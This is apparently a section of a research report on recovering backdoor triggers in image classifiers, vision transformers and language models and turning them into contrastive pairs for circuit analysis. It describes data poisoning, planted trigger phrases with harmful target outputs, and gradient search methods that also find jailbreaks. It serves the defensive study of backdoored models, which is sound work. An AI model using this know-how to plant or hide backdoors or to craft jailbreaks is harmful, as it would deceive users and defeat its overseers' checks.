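Here f is the model, whose weights stay fixed, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model assigns yₜ a high probability. The term |m| is the sum of all mask values. For a mask of zeros and ones, it equals the number of pixels covered, so a 4 × 4 square has size 16. The weight λ sets how much reliability the search gives up to make the patch smaller.

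### Adjusting the penalty weight

No single λ suits every model. If it is too low, the patch spreads over much of the image, and if it is too high, the patch shrinks until it no longer changes the label. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images receive the suspected label. The published code, Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, does this as follows:

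1. λ starts at 0, so the search first looks for any patch that works, whatever its size.
2. After ten steps in a row with at least 99% success, λ rises to a preset starting value.
3. From then on, ten successful steps in a row multiply λ by 1.5, and ten unsuccessful ones divide it by 1.5^1.5, or about 1.84. (A comment in the file wrongly gives the second factor as the square root of 1.5.)
4. The search stops early once λ has moved both up and down and the best mask has almost stopped shrinking for 20 steps.

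The program returns the smallest mask that reached a 99% attack success rate. If no mask did, it returns the last one it tried without flagging the failure. It also measures the success rate on the same images it uses to optimise the patch. A defender should therefore measure the rate again on fresh images before using the patch.

### The outlier test

The defender does not know the target label, so the search has to run once for every label. This gives 43 patches for GTSRB, each of which makes the model output its label on nearly all images. To decide whether one is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). One takes the median of the mask sizes, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of label i, with mask size sᵢ, is

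$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful here because a few extreme values, such as unusually small masks, hardly change them but would distort a mean and standard deviation. Neural Cleanse treats a label as infected, meaning that a backdoor leads to it, if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

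A sample run of the code on a backdoored GTSRB model gives a median mask size of 64.47 and a deviation of 13.24. The smallest mask, for label 33, has a size of 16.12. Its index is (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65, so the test flags it. Any mask smaller than about 38 would count as an outlier. The deviation evidently includes the factor 1.4826, which puts the MAD at about 8.93. The flagged mask's size is close to 16, the size of the 4 × 4 square that is the standard trigger in the GTSRB experiments.

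Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and a clean version of each. All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. But the threshold can produce many false alarms when a model has many labels. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, it would flag about 2.3% of labels by chance, which is about one label in a model with 43 and 29 in a model with 1,283. The backdoored face-recognition model, which has 1,283 labels, produced 23 false alarms, though its clean counterpart produced none. A flagged label is worth investigating, but its patch is only a candidate trigger.

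### Turning the patch into a contrastive pair

For circuit discovery, the useful result is the recovered patch, which consists of a mask m* and a pattern Δ*. A defender can stamp the patch on images that the search did not use and that do not belong to the target class, and keep it if nearly all of them switch to the target label. The stamped images are the triggered inputs, and the output metric can be the logit difference between the target label and the image's correct label.

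The obvious control input is the same image without a patch. But the patch also hides part of the image and adds edges that weren't there before, so patching activations between the two would pick up components that respond to any sticker. A better control keeps the mask and swaps the pattern for an inert one, Δ₀:

$$x_{\text{triggered}} - x_{\text{control}} = m^*\,(\Delta^* - \Delta_0)$$

The image x cancels out, so the two inputs differ by the same amount at the same pixels in every pair. If the control were the unpatched image, the difference would be m\*(Δ\* − x), which depends on what the patch covers.

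Shuffling the recovered pixels within the mask produces an inert pattern with the same colours, but it leaves a plain white square unchanged. A grey or randomly coloured square would be an alternative in that case. The model should classify the control images about as accurately as it classifies the same images without a patch. It also makes sense to use several inert patterns, as Lasnier and colleagues did with their fake Latin phrases.

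Work on repairing models already uses pairs of this kind. In *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022) use Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger patch for a target label that they assume the defender has already identified. They stamp the patch on clean images and compare the features (the activations passed to the final classification layer) of the stamped and clean versions. They then fine-tune the model so that its features for a stamped image move towards the original model's features for the clean image and away from the original model's features for the stamped one.

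With 5% of the clean training data, this lowered the attack success rate for a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, from 99.6% to 2.2%. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. When Yue and colleagues used better triggers for the same repair, the attack success rate fell to 1.3% with an inversion method given the trigger's size and location, and to 0.7% with the real trigger.

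The small gap between 2.2% and 0.7% suggests that an approximate trigger is good enough for repair, at least with a simple patch. Circuit discovery probably needs a more accurate trigger. Unlike fine-tuning, it has to identify the components that implement the backdoor, and an approximate trigger may activate others. Wang and colleagues did find that recovered and real triggers activate many of the same neurons, so a recovered trigger may still be adequate. Yue and colleagues also use the unpatched image as the control. This suits repair, which aims to make the model ignore the patch altogether, but a circuit found this way would include the model's general responses to a patch.

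Activation patching works on image pairs. The student report *What can activation patching tell us about adversarial examples* applied it and a form of circuit discovery to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, using images with added noise that makes the model misclassify them.

### What the search returns when its assumptions fail

The search always returns a mask and pattern for each label, even when the real trigger is nothing like a small patch. How useful the result is depends on which assumption has failed.

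A trigger's size mostly affects whether it is detected. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the GTSRB trigger, the recovered mask grew with it, and beyond 14 × 14 pixels (19% of the image) it was no longer unusually small compared with the masks for other labels. In the 1,283-label face model, they could still detect triggers covering 39% of the image, because without a backdoor it takes a very large patch to make the model classify every face as one particular person. A defender who suspects a label for some other reason could therefore still try the patch recovered for it, even if the outlier test did not flag that label.

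Triggers that aren't fixed patches are a more serious problem. Some attacks warp the whole image slightly, and others compute a different pattern for every image. No single mask and pattern can reproduce either kind. The search can still return a patch that forces the target label, but the patch may work by overwhelming the classifier rather than by activating the backdoor. Pairs built from it would then lead to the wrong circuit, even with an attack success rate of 99%. One of the backdoors that Yue and colleagues tried to repair overlays faint stripes on the whole image. Repairing it with the recovered trigger reduced accuracy from 84.6% to about 74%, which they blame on poor inversion. With the real trigger, accuracy stayed at about 82%.

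The search takes longer when there are more labels. On the face model, which has 1,283 labels, it took about 15 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues say the full analysis of their most complicated models can take up to 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping all the searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. This shortcut still requires a list of possible labels, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

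The outlier test also relies on most labels being uninfected. When more than 8 of the 43 GTSRB labels had separate backdoors, small masks were too common to stand out. The search still recovered the right trigger for every infected label, so the defender would have usable patches but could not use the outlier test to pick them out.

In the opposite arrangement, several triggers share one target label, and one run of the search recovers only one of them. Wang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB with nine white squares at different positions. They alternated between recovering a trigger and retraining the model to ignore it, and after three rounds the attack success rate for all nine was below 5%. Retraining changes the network under study, so for circuit discovery, patches recovered in later rounds should be tested and paired on the original model. A circuit based on the first patch alone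 could miss whatever detects the other eight squares.

Some backdoors work only on images from particular classes. A search over all images then has to find a patch that also makes the model assign the target label to images from the unaffected classes, so the mask will tend to be too large to stand out from the masks for other labels. Wang and colleagues instead ran the search for each pair of source and target labels, and this succeeded on the one backdoored digit classifier they tried. For GTSRB, this would take 1,806 searches (43 × 42) rather than 43. The contrastive pairs would also have to use images from the source class, since the patch doesn't trigger the backdoor on other images.

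A patch optimised on too few clean images may fit those images but fail on others, which testing on held-out images would reveal. Yue and colleagues found that inversion was poor with only 1% of the training data, and that repairs based on it reduced accuracy. The search requires gradients, but anyone who can patch activations can normally compute them.

### Successors to Neural Cleanse

Later methods also search for a trigger but change what it can look like. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe several in *BAN* and compare them on the same models.

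TABOR keeps the mask and pattern and adds more penalty terms (regularisers) to the objective. They target two faults in recovered patches: some are large and do not overlap the real trigger, and others overlap it but include redundant noise. A cleaner patch would leave fewer irrelevant differences between the two inputs used for circuit discovery. But TABOR still assumes a fixed patch.

FeatureRE constrains the search by the trigger's effect on the model's features instead of the number of pixels it covers. It relies on the observation that a hyperplane (a flat boundary in the space of activations) can separate the features of backdoored inputs from those of ordinary ones. Unicorn generalises this by learning an invertible transformation from images into another space and searching for the trigger there. In a suitable space, a warp that changes every pixel might be a simple change.

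BTI-DBF starts by separating benign from backdoor features, and so avoids a search for every label. It learns a mask m over the features g(x), such that the features it keeps give the correct label y and the ones it discards do not:

$$\min_m\; L\big(f_L(g(x)\,m),\, y\big) - L\big(f_L(g(x)(1-m)),\, y\big)$$

Here f_L is the final classification layer and L is the classification loss. BTI-DBF then trains a generator, a network that alters each image so that its benign features change little and its backdoor features change a lot. Xu and colleagues noticed that nothing in the mask's objective stops it from keeping every feature. On models with an ordinary patch backdoor, the mask kept nearly all of them, and BTI-DBF detected the backdoor in only 5 of 20 models. Adding a penalty on the mask's size, much like the λ|m| in Neural Cleanse, raised the number detected to 18.

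BAN, Xu and colleagues' own method, combines the penalised feature mask with small changes to the model's weights, chosen to increase its errors on clean images. With these changes, a backdoored model tends to misclassify clean images as the target label. The table gives the number of models each method flagged, out of 20 of each type. All are ResNet18 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

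| Method | Form of the candidate trigger | No backdoor | Fixed patch | Warped image | Pattern differs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Mask and pattern | 0 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| TABOR | Mask and pattern | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | Input change defined by its effect on features | 2 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Unicorn | Trigger in a transformed space | 6 | 18 | 20 | 11 |
| BTI-DBF with penalty | Generator that alters each image | 0 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
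| BAN | None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

On fixed patches, Neural Cleanse did at least as well as the methods designed to replace it. Xu and colleagues think this is because a simple patch affects the late features less than more elaborate triggers do, so methods that look for a strong effect can miss it. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would benefit from running both a pixel search and a feature-based one.

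The comparison measures detection, and a method can detect a backdoor without producing anything that can be used to build pairs. BAN has the best results but identifies a target label rather than a trigger. BTI-DBF's generator supplies triggered inputs but has no mask to reuse for the control. The closest equivalent would be a different alteration of about the same strength that does not change the label, and finding one for each image is harder than recolouring a square.

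### Vision transformers

Circuit discovery as described so far traces attention heads and MLPs, but Xu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, which have no attention heads. Vision transformers (ViTs) are image models that do have them. A ViT cuts the image into square tiles, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a token. It makes its prediction from an extra class token, which collects information from the others. Backdoors work well in these models. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022), both a corner patch and a warp reached attack success rates above 96% on every dataset tested.

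One advantage of image pairs for studying transformer circuits is that every image of a given size has the same number of tokens. The defender doesn't need to match lengths, as they did with the nine-token Latin phrases, and EAP-IG can blend the two inputs without adjustment. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 tiles, each of which becomes a token. A 24 × 24 square in the corner, the size Wang and colleagues used at this resolution, touches four of them. If the control has the same mask, the two inputs differ only in those four tokens, so any difference elsewhere in the network must have come from them.

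This works only if the mask is exactly zero outside the patch. The masks in Wang's code can get very close to zero without reaching it, so the recovered pattern may leave faint traces in all 196 tiles. The defender can remove these traces by setting small mask values to zero, and should then check that the patch still works.

Inversion is less certain to find the real trigger in a ViT. Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, found that altered triggers, including ones moved to the same position in another tile, activate backdoors more often in ViTs than in convolutional networks. They attribute the effect at matching positions across tiles to the ViT's use of the same weights to turn every tile into a token. The search could therefore end at any of several patches that work about equally well. This also limits the choice of control, since a moved or recoloured patch may still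 activate the backdoor.

The feature-based successors have a different problem with ViTs. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods generally look for a set of backdoor neurons. A feature in a transformer's residual stream need not line up with individual neurons, so a mask that switches neurons on and off may not isolate it. The methods also examine only the final features, whereas a circuit runs through all the layers.

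Karayalçin and colleagues worked with the real trigger. They took pairs of images with and without it, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer l:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \big(x_t^l - x^l\big)$$

where xₜ is the version of x with the trigger and n is the number of pairs. They then changed the weights so that no component could write along this direction in the residual stream. Across 33 ViTs, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a trigger blended into the whole image on one dataset. The models classified only 65% of triggered images correctly after the change, at least partly because the trigger also distorts the image.

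Adding the direction to clean images, one layer at a time, showed how the trigger's effect moves through the model. For fixed triggers, adding it to all tokens produced the target label even in the earliest layers. Adding it to the class token alone had little effect in the early layers, then became effective over two or three layers, whose position depended on the attack. This resembles the Gaperon result, where the signal forms at the trigger tokens and then collects at one position. For triggers that vary between images, adding one fixed direction in the early layers worked less well.

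These results show that pairs can locate a backdoor's effect in a ViT when they are built with the exact trigger. A defender could compute the same average from a recovered patch and its mask-matched control, but Karayalçin and colleagues leave to future work both finding directions without the trigger and studying backdoor circuits in general. They also used the unpatched image as the control, so the average for a patch trigger may include the model's response to part of the image being covered.

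Attention maps, which show the image regions each head attends to, offer a partial check on a recovered patch. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that maps explaining a ViT's prediction highlight the trigger clearly, while those for convolutional networks do not. *DetectViT* (2026) reports that a conspicuous local trigger draws all the attention heads in a layer to the same small region, while a trigger spread over the image captures some heads fully and others only partly. If the heads converge on the recovered patch but not on the inert one, the recovered patch probably resembles the trigger in more than visibility. But when every head attends to the trigger, the maps cannot show which heads pass its effect on to the class token, so activation patching is still needed to find them.

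## Recovering triggers made of text

Neural Cleanse does not work directly on text because words, unlike pixel values, have no continuum between them. The trigger's length and position are also unknown, and there may be no short list of labels to test. Researchers have found ways around each of these obstacles, mostly to determine whether a model has a backdoor. Some of their methods can detect a backdoor without producing a phrase that a defender could put into a prompt.

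### What changes when the input is text

Let x ⊕ t be the prompt x with the string t inserted, and let y be the suspected target. The search then solves

$$\min_t\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f(x \oplus t),\, y\big)$$

which is the Neural Cleanse objective with a string in place of the patch and no size penalty. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, point out that gradients cannot reach t. The string consists of discrete tokens, and the model looks up each token's embedding in a table, an operation with no gradient.

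The trigger's length is a problem because a search can gradually shrink an image patch but cannot remove part of a word. Starting with a long string does not help, because, as Liu, Shen and colleagues note in *PICCOLO*, an optimiser can easily find a sequence of words that pushes every sentence to a chosen sentiment, even in a clean model. Position also matters, since some triggers in TrojAI, a series of backdoor-detection contests organised by the US research agency IARPA, work only in the second half of the text.

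A sentiment classifier has two labels, so a defender can run the search twice, once for each. A generative model can produce any text, so the defender cannot run a search for every possible target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the target "Micheal! He is the best". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that target is one of up to 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3.4 × 10³¹.

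### Soft triggers and hard triggers

The simplest way to get gradients is to optimise the embeddings directly instead of looking up tokens in the embedding table. This produces a soft trigger, a set of vectors that need not correspond to any tokens, whereas a hard trigger consists of real tokens.

Soft triggers are easy to optimise because the search can move in any direction. BERT, a common base for text classifiers, has about 30,000 tokens, each embedded as an isolated point in a 768-dimensional space. Training teaches the model how to respond only at those points. Elsewhere its behaviour is largely arbitrary, and an optimiser can find many places where it outputs the target label. Shen and colleagues obtained extremely low losses on a clean sentiment model as well as a backdoored one, so a successful soft trigger is not good evidence of a backdoor.

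A soft trigger often becomes much less effective when converted into words. Liu and colleagues describe a TrojAI classifier whose trigger is the word "immensity". Their soft trigger changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", had an attack success rate of only 25%.

No user could type a soft trigger, because typed text can only produce vectors from the embedding table. A researcher with access to the weights can still insert the soft trigger's vectors after the lookup and run activation patching, but the attacker could not have used the resulting input, and this may change the circuit that patching finds. The noise controls in Gaperon have the same problem, since random vectors do not correspond to text either.

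### Rounding a distribution over tokens

Dynamic bound-scaling starts with a soft trigger and gradually forces it to become a hard one. Each trigger position i has a weight αᵢⱼ for every token j in the vocabulary, and the weights at each position sum to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. The search adjusts underlying scores wᵢⱼ, which determine the weights through a softmax with temperature τ:

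$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_{ik}/\tau)}$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At τ = 1 their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the model receives a blend of the two. At τ = 0.1 the first token's weight is 0.99995, so the input is almost identical to a real token. But a search that uses a low temperature from the start tends to get stuck on tokens that do not activate the backdoor, because the loss changes abruptly from one token to the next.

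Shen and colleagues therefore change the temperature as they go:

1. Start with a high temperature and optimise the scores until the loss falls below a preset bound.
2. Halve the temperature and continue.
3. If the loss is above the bound at a later check, multiply the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to the scores.
4. Save a trigger only if every position puts all its weight on one token and the loss is below the bound.

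Backtracking works because the real trigger should have a very low loss at any temperature, so if the loss stays high, the search is in the wrong place. An attacker can make the trigger harder to find by training the backdoor to respond only when every trigger word is present. Detection accuracy was 87.5% for such an attack, compared with 95% and 100% for two others.

The defender doesn't need to know the target label but does need a list of labels, because the search runs once for each. Using 20 sample texts, the method correctly classified 90.5% of the question-answering models in one TrojAI test set as clean or backdoored. This result measures detection and doesn't show how often the recovered string matched the real trigger.

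### Searching for whole words

The classifier described above splits the trigger word "immensity" into three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, an earlier method that optimises each token position separately, returned "im", "van" and "duty" instead. Together these had a success rate of 70%, compared with 100% for the real trigger.

PICCOLO avoids such mixtures by optimising over words. It uses a vocabulary of 7,000 common words and a fixed matrix that converts each word into its tokens. If x is the distribution over words, the embeddings that the model receives are

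$$e = x\, M_{\text{word→token}}\, M_{\text{token→embedding}}$$

Increasing the weight of "immensity" now increases "im", "men" and "sity" together, each in its own position. The objective combines the loss for the suspected label, a term that favours activations important to that label, and a penalty when too many words have large weights. If a clean model for the same task is available, another term penalises words that also change the clean model's output. Like dynamic bound-scaling, PICCOLO tries every label as a possible target.

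Liu and colleagues then test the most likely words individually and in pairs, and flag the model if any word or pair succeeds more than 90% of the time. If none does, they measure how closely the directions that encode a word's presence align with those that most influence the classifier. Strong alignment suggests that the word belongs to a trigger, even if it has no effect by itself.

This can expose a backdoor without yielding a triggered input. In one model, the trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it had a high success rate. The three words "discern belief commentator" worked together, but "commentator" ranked only 330th among the recovered words, and there are about six million ways to choose three words from 330, ignoring order. PICCOLO could flag the model because of the word "belief", but inserting "belief"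 into a prompt would not activate the backdoor.

The recovered words could still narrow a later search. In TrojAI's round 6 training set, PICCOLO ranked at least one real trigger word in its top 20 for 11 of 12 DistilBERT models and 10 of 12 GPT models. But detection depends on whether PICCOLO's vocabulary contains the trigger words. When Liu and colleagues used trigger words from outside the original 7,000-word vocabulary, the detection rate was 58%. Expanding the vocabulary to 14,000 words, including the triggers, raised it to 83%.

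### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

Universal adversarial triggers (UAT), a method from 2019, keep the trigger hard throughout. The search starts with an arbitrary string and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding eᵢ at one position. The predicted effect of replacing that token with token c is

$$\Delta L \approx \big(e(c) - e_i\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

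One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The search picks a token with a large predicted fall in loss and moves on to another position. The formula is a linear approximation, like edge attribution patching, and can be wrong for the same reason: the distance between two tokens is too large for a local gradient to be reliable. On one backdoored question-answering model, Shen and colleagues found that UAT's loss fluctuated and the search ended with a poor trigger.

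Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the estimates only to shortlist replacement tokens. It generates many candidate strings, each with one token swapped for a shortlisted one, runs the model on all of them and keeps the string with the lowest actual loss. This takes more computation but avoids accepting a swap based on the gradient estimate alone.

GCG is best known for finding jailbreaks, strings that make a chat model comply with a harmful request. A jailbreak may need to work on only one prompt, whereas a backdoor trigger should work on nearly all of them. The inversion objective therefore adds up the loss over several clean prompts xᵢ and over every token of the target response a:

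$$L(b, a) = \sum_i \sum_t -\log P\big(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1},\; x_i \oplus b\big)$$

where b is the candidate trigger. The defender has to supply the target response, or a label in the case of a classifier.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by optimising the trigger and target together. They adjusted the trigger to make the model's next-token probabilities as similar as possible across prompts, then took the most likely token as the first token of the target. They repeated this for each later token while trying to preserve the ones already chosen. They tested this on Llama-2-7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence defending animal cruelty. After 1,000 steps, GCG, UAT, dynamic bound-scaling and a fourth optimiser all reached a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

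This illustration uses only one model and doesn't show that GCG would fail if the defender knew the target. But the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed that knowing the target doesn't guarantee finding the original trigger.

### Finding the target first

BAIT searches for the backdoor's target response instead of its trigger. It relies on a side effect of training a model to predict text one token at a time. One of the backdoors that Shen, Cheng and colleagues studied produces "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Training on this sentence teaches the model to produce it after the trigger, and also to continue it from its first few words. Ordinary responses rarely begin with those words, so the words can prompt the rest of the sentence even without the trigger.

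Their theorem gives a lower bound on the average probability Q(t) that the model produces the t-th target token when the earlier ones are already present. Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples, α and β the probabilities of the correct full response on poisoned and clean examples, m the length of the response and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then, approximately,

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\, \alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\, \alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1 - \beta^{1/m}}{|V| - 1}}$$

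The last term in the denominator represents the chance that a clean example would contain the same token. This term is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. If the poisoning rate is much larger than 1/|V|, dropping the term simplifies the bound to α^((t+1)/m), which doesn't depend on the poisoning rate. For a ten-token target with α = 0.8, the bound at the last token is 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78.

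The derivation assumes that the target appears only in the poisoned data and that the model learns all its tokens about equally well. Neither holds exactly, but measurements on four models were broadly consistent with the bound. The search works as follows:

1. Append each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to about 20 clean prompts as the beginning of a response.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
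3. If one token clearly dominates, add it to the response. If the probabilities are very spread out, abandon the sequence. In intermediate cases, try several leading tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
4. Continue to a fixed maximum length or the end of the response, and score the whole sequence by the average probability of its tokens.

Looking one token ahead helps when 20 prompts give a misleading average. In the kidnapping example, the estimated probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so always choosing the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a low score. With several hundred prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

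Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Five trigger-inversion baselines averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights or gradients.

The defender does not have to know the target, but the target should be nearly the same text on every prompt. Khilar's backdoor has no such target because it repeats a different guess each time, and the Gaperon backdoors have none because they switch the language of any continuation. When BAIT succeeds, it gives the defender a target to use in a trigger search such as GCG, but not a triggered input.

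### CSO-LLM and words that imitate a trigger

A string can produce the target behaviour through its ordinary meaning. For example, the word "magnificent" pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to exclude such strings in *CSO-LLM*. They study language models used as classifiers, with a fixed list of one-token answers, and test each answer as a possible target.

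Their first experiment shows why success rate alone is not enough. They trained Flan-T5-small on film reviews and poisoned 0.5% of the negative reviews with the trigger "Tell me seriously." and the label "positive". The trigger worked on every test review. They then ranked candidates z by

$$M_t(z) = \text{average of } \big[\,p(s) - p(t)\,\big]$$

where p(s) is the probability of the review's correct label s, and p(t) that of the suspected target t, after adding z. A lower value means a stronger push towards the target. "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" only 830th. Among three-token candidates, "rolls deeply eficient" scored −0.9990, while the real trigger scored −0.9883 and ranked 1,892nd. Pairs built from the top candidate would mostly trace how the model recognises praise.

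Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on activations inside the model. Let φ(x) be the activation vector at the last token of input x in a chosen layer. The penalty is

$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\varphi(x \oplus z) - \varphi(x),\;\; \varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\big)$$

where x comes from another class and x′ from the target class. The first vector is the change that the candidate causes, and the second points from, say, a negative review to a positive one. "Effective" moves the activations partly in that direction, whereas the real trigger moves them slightly away from it on most pairs of reviews. The complete objective is J = M + λC. With λ = 50, "seriously" rises to second place among single tokens and "Effective" falls to 2,354th.

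The search ranks all single tokens by J and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every token to each of these in every order, keeps the best 20 again, and stops once an extra token improves the score by less than 5%. To choose λ and the layer, Li and colleagues plant their own trigger, "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and see which settings reveal it best.

The table shows how many real trigger tokens each method recovered in ten backdoored Qwen3-0.6B models. The results are for the higher of two poisoning rates, with the poisoned examples' labels changed to the target. SST-2 is a sentiment dataset with two labels, and the Yahoo dataset has seven question topics.

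| Method | "Tell me seriously", SST-2 | "Tell me seriously", Yahoo | "mb", SST-2 | "mb", Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 30/30 | 29/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Same search without the penalty | 1/30 | 9/30 | 1/10 | 10/10 |
| UAT | 1/30 | 0/30 | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 0/30 | 3/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| GBDA | 0/30 | 0/30 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| PICCOLO | 2/30 | 1/30 | not tested | not tested |

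CSO-LLM performs far better than the other methods on the three-token trigger. The one-token trigger "mb" is much easier to find, and on Yahoo an exhaustive search finds it every time even without the penalty. On SST-2 the penalty makes a large difference, probably because so many ordinary words express approval. PICCOLO could not find "mb" because the string was not in its vocabulary.

These figures measure token recall, the share of the real trigger's tokens that appear anywhere in the recovered string, regardless of their order or any extra tokens. For the larger Qwen3-4B model on Yahoo, with poisoned examples that kept their correct labels, CSO-LLM recovered 25 of 30 tokens. Between five and eight of the ten recovered strings contained all of the trigger's tokens, depending on how the five missing tokens were distributed. Even where recall was 30 out of 30, exact recovery is likely but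 not certain.

The comparison with other methods also needs some caution because Li and colleagues adapted the baselines to new kinds of models, and PICCOLO was never meant to reconstruct complete phrases. Their results for the search without the penalty are also identical across several combinations of model and dataset, which suggests a copying error. CSO-LLM's advantage is large enough that these problems probably don't change the ranking, but the exact margins are less reliable.

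CSO-LLM is also slow. It took 1,400 minutes per model on SST-2 with Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 75 for UAT and 8 for dynamic bound-scaling. By Li and colleagues' running-time formula, searching for triggers of up to three tokens takes as long as 101 passes over the vocabulary for each label, and searching up to nine tokens, the length of Gaperon's French trigger, would take as long as 881. The search could also discard an essential word early if that word has little effect by itself, as "discern" did in the PICCOLO example. If a model has memorised its poisoning data, extracting those examples, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, might make the search unnecessary.

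The penalty can cause CSO-LLM to miss triggers that resemble the target class. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", CSO-LLM detected none of the ten backdoors. But that attack was less selective, as other words of praise also activated it, with a median success rate of 42%.

### When the trigger is a style

A search for a fixed string cannot recover a trigger such as biblical style or a particular sentence structure, but it may find fragments of one. For example, one attack rewrites sentences to begin with a clause such as "when you see a child suffer". Liu and colleagues could detect it because phrases like "when you" became much more common in the poisoned data. But adding "when you" to a prompt is a different intervention from rewriting the whole sentence, and may activate the backdoor less reliably.

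*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to work out the rewriting rule instead. The language model is given training examples with the suspected target label, proposes a pattern and applies it to examples with other labels. The backdoored model's loss on the results then guides the next proposal. In one case, the language model identified "cf" in a film review and learned to insert it into others. For style triggers, the output is a set of instructions for rewriting any prompt, which a defender needs to make triggered inputs.

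This approach requires the poisoned training data, which many defenders do not have. Zhang and colleagues evaluate it by how well the generated triggers help repair the model. Repair reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, but this does not measure how closely the rewritten texts match the attacker's.

### From a recovered string to a contrastive pair

Suppose a search on the sentiment classifier returns "Tell me seriously". As with a recovered patch, the defender should first test the string on fresh examples, here negative reviews. With text, the position also matters. Li and colleagues put their candidates after the review and the instruction, where they had planted the trigger. A real defender would not know the trigger's position, and should test the string before the review, between the review and the instruction, and at the end. Using the same position in every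 pair makes the results easier to average.

The defender should insert the candidate trigger as text and tokenise the whole prompt again, because a search over token IDs can return a sequence that the tokenizer never produces from typed text. For example, the search might return two short tokens that the tokenizer always merges into one. A space before the string can also change its first token. If the tokens change, the defender has to measure the success rate again. If the string no longer works, the search found a sequence of real tokens that no user could type.

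The control string should have the same number of tokens as the recovered string, both in total and in each word, as the fake Latin triggers did in Gaperon. The control for "Immensity" should be another single word of three tokens, since three short words would add word boundaries that some attention heads might respond to. For "Tell me seriously", the control could be "Ask him quietly" if each word is a single token. If the recovered string is ungrammatical, the control should be too. Shuffling the recovered words is risky because the result may still activate the backdoor, as it usually did in Gaperon.

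The control also needs about the same ordinary association with the target as the candidate. If the candidate contains a word of praise and the control doesn't, patching will pick up the components that respond to praise. The defender can check this by comparing the two strings on a clean model for the same task, if one is available. As with image patches, it is best to use several controls and check that none of them changes the suspect model's answers.

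With one-token answers such as "positive" and "negative", the output metric is the logit difference. For a fixed target sentence, it is usually best to measure at the first token where the target and ordinary responses differ, rather than add up the log probabilities of all the target's tokens. BAIT works because later target tokens are likely even without the trigger once the earlier ones are present, so most of the difference between the triggered and control inputs should be at the beginning of the response.

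A style may lack a single target token but can have a set of typical ones. For example, Kulumba and colleagues compared the average logits of French and English tokens. For a policy such as agreeing with the user, the relevant tokens can differ from prompt to prompt. In Khilar's example, they are the user's guess and the correct capital.

Some policies affect the whole response, for example by making the model write insecure code. The defender can then generate one response r⁺ from the triggered input and another, r⁻, from its control, keep both texts fixed, and score any input x by

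$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|r^+|} \log P(r^+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|r^-|} \log P(r^- \mid x)$$

where |r| is the number of tokens in a response. S can replace the logit difference in the recovery formula, and it has gradients, so it also works with edge attribution patching. Because early tokens can make later ones predictable regardless of the trigger, it may help to score only the first part of each response. S can also rise because a patch favours the particular wording of r⁺. The defender should therefore let the patched model generate new responses and check, with a separate classifier or by reading them, whether the policy itself has changed.

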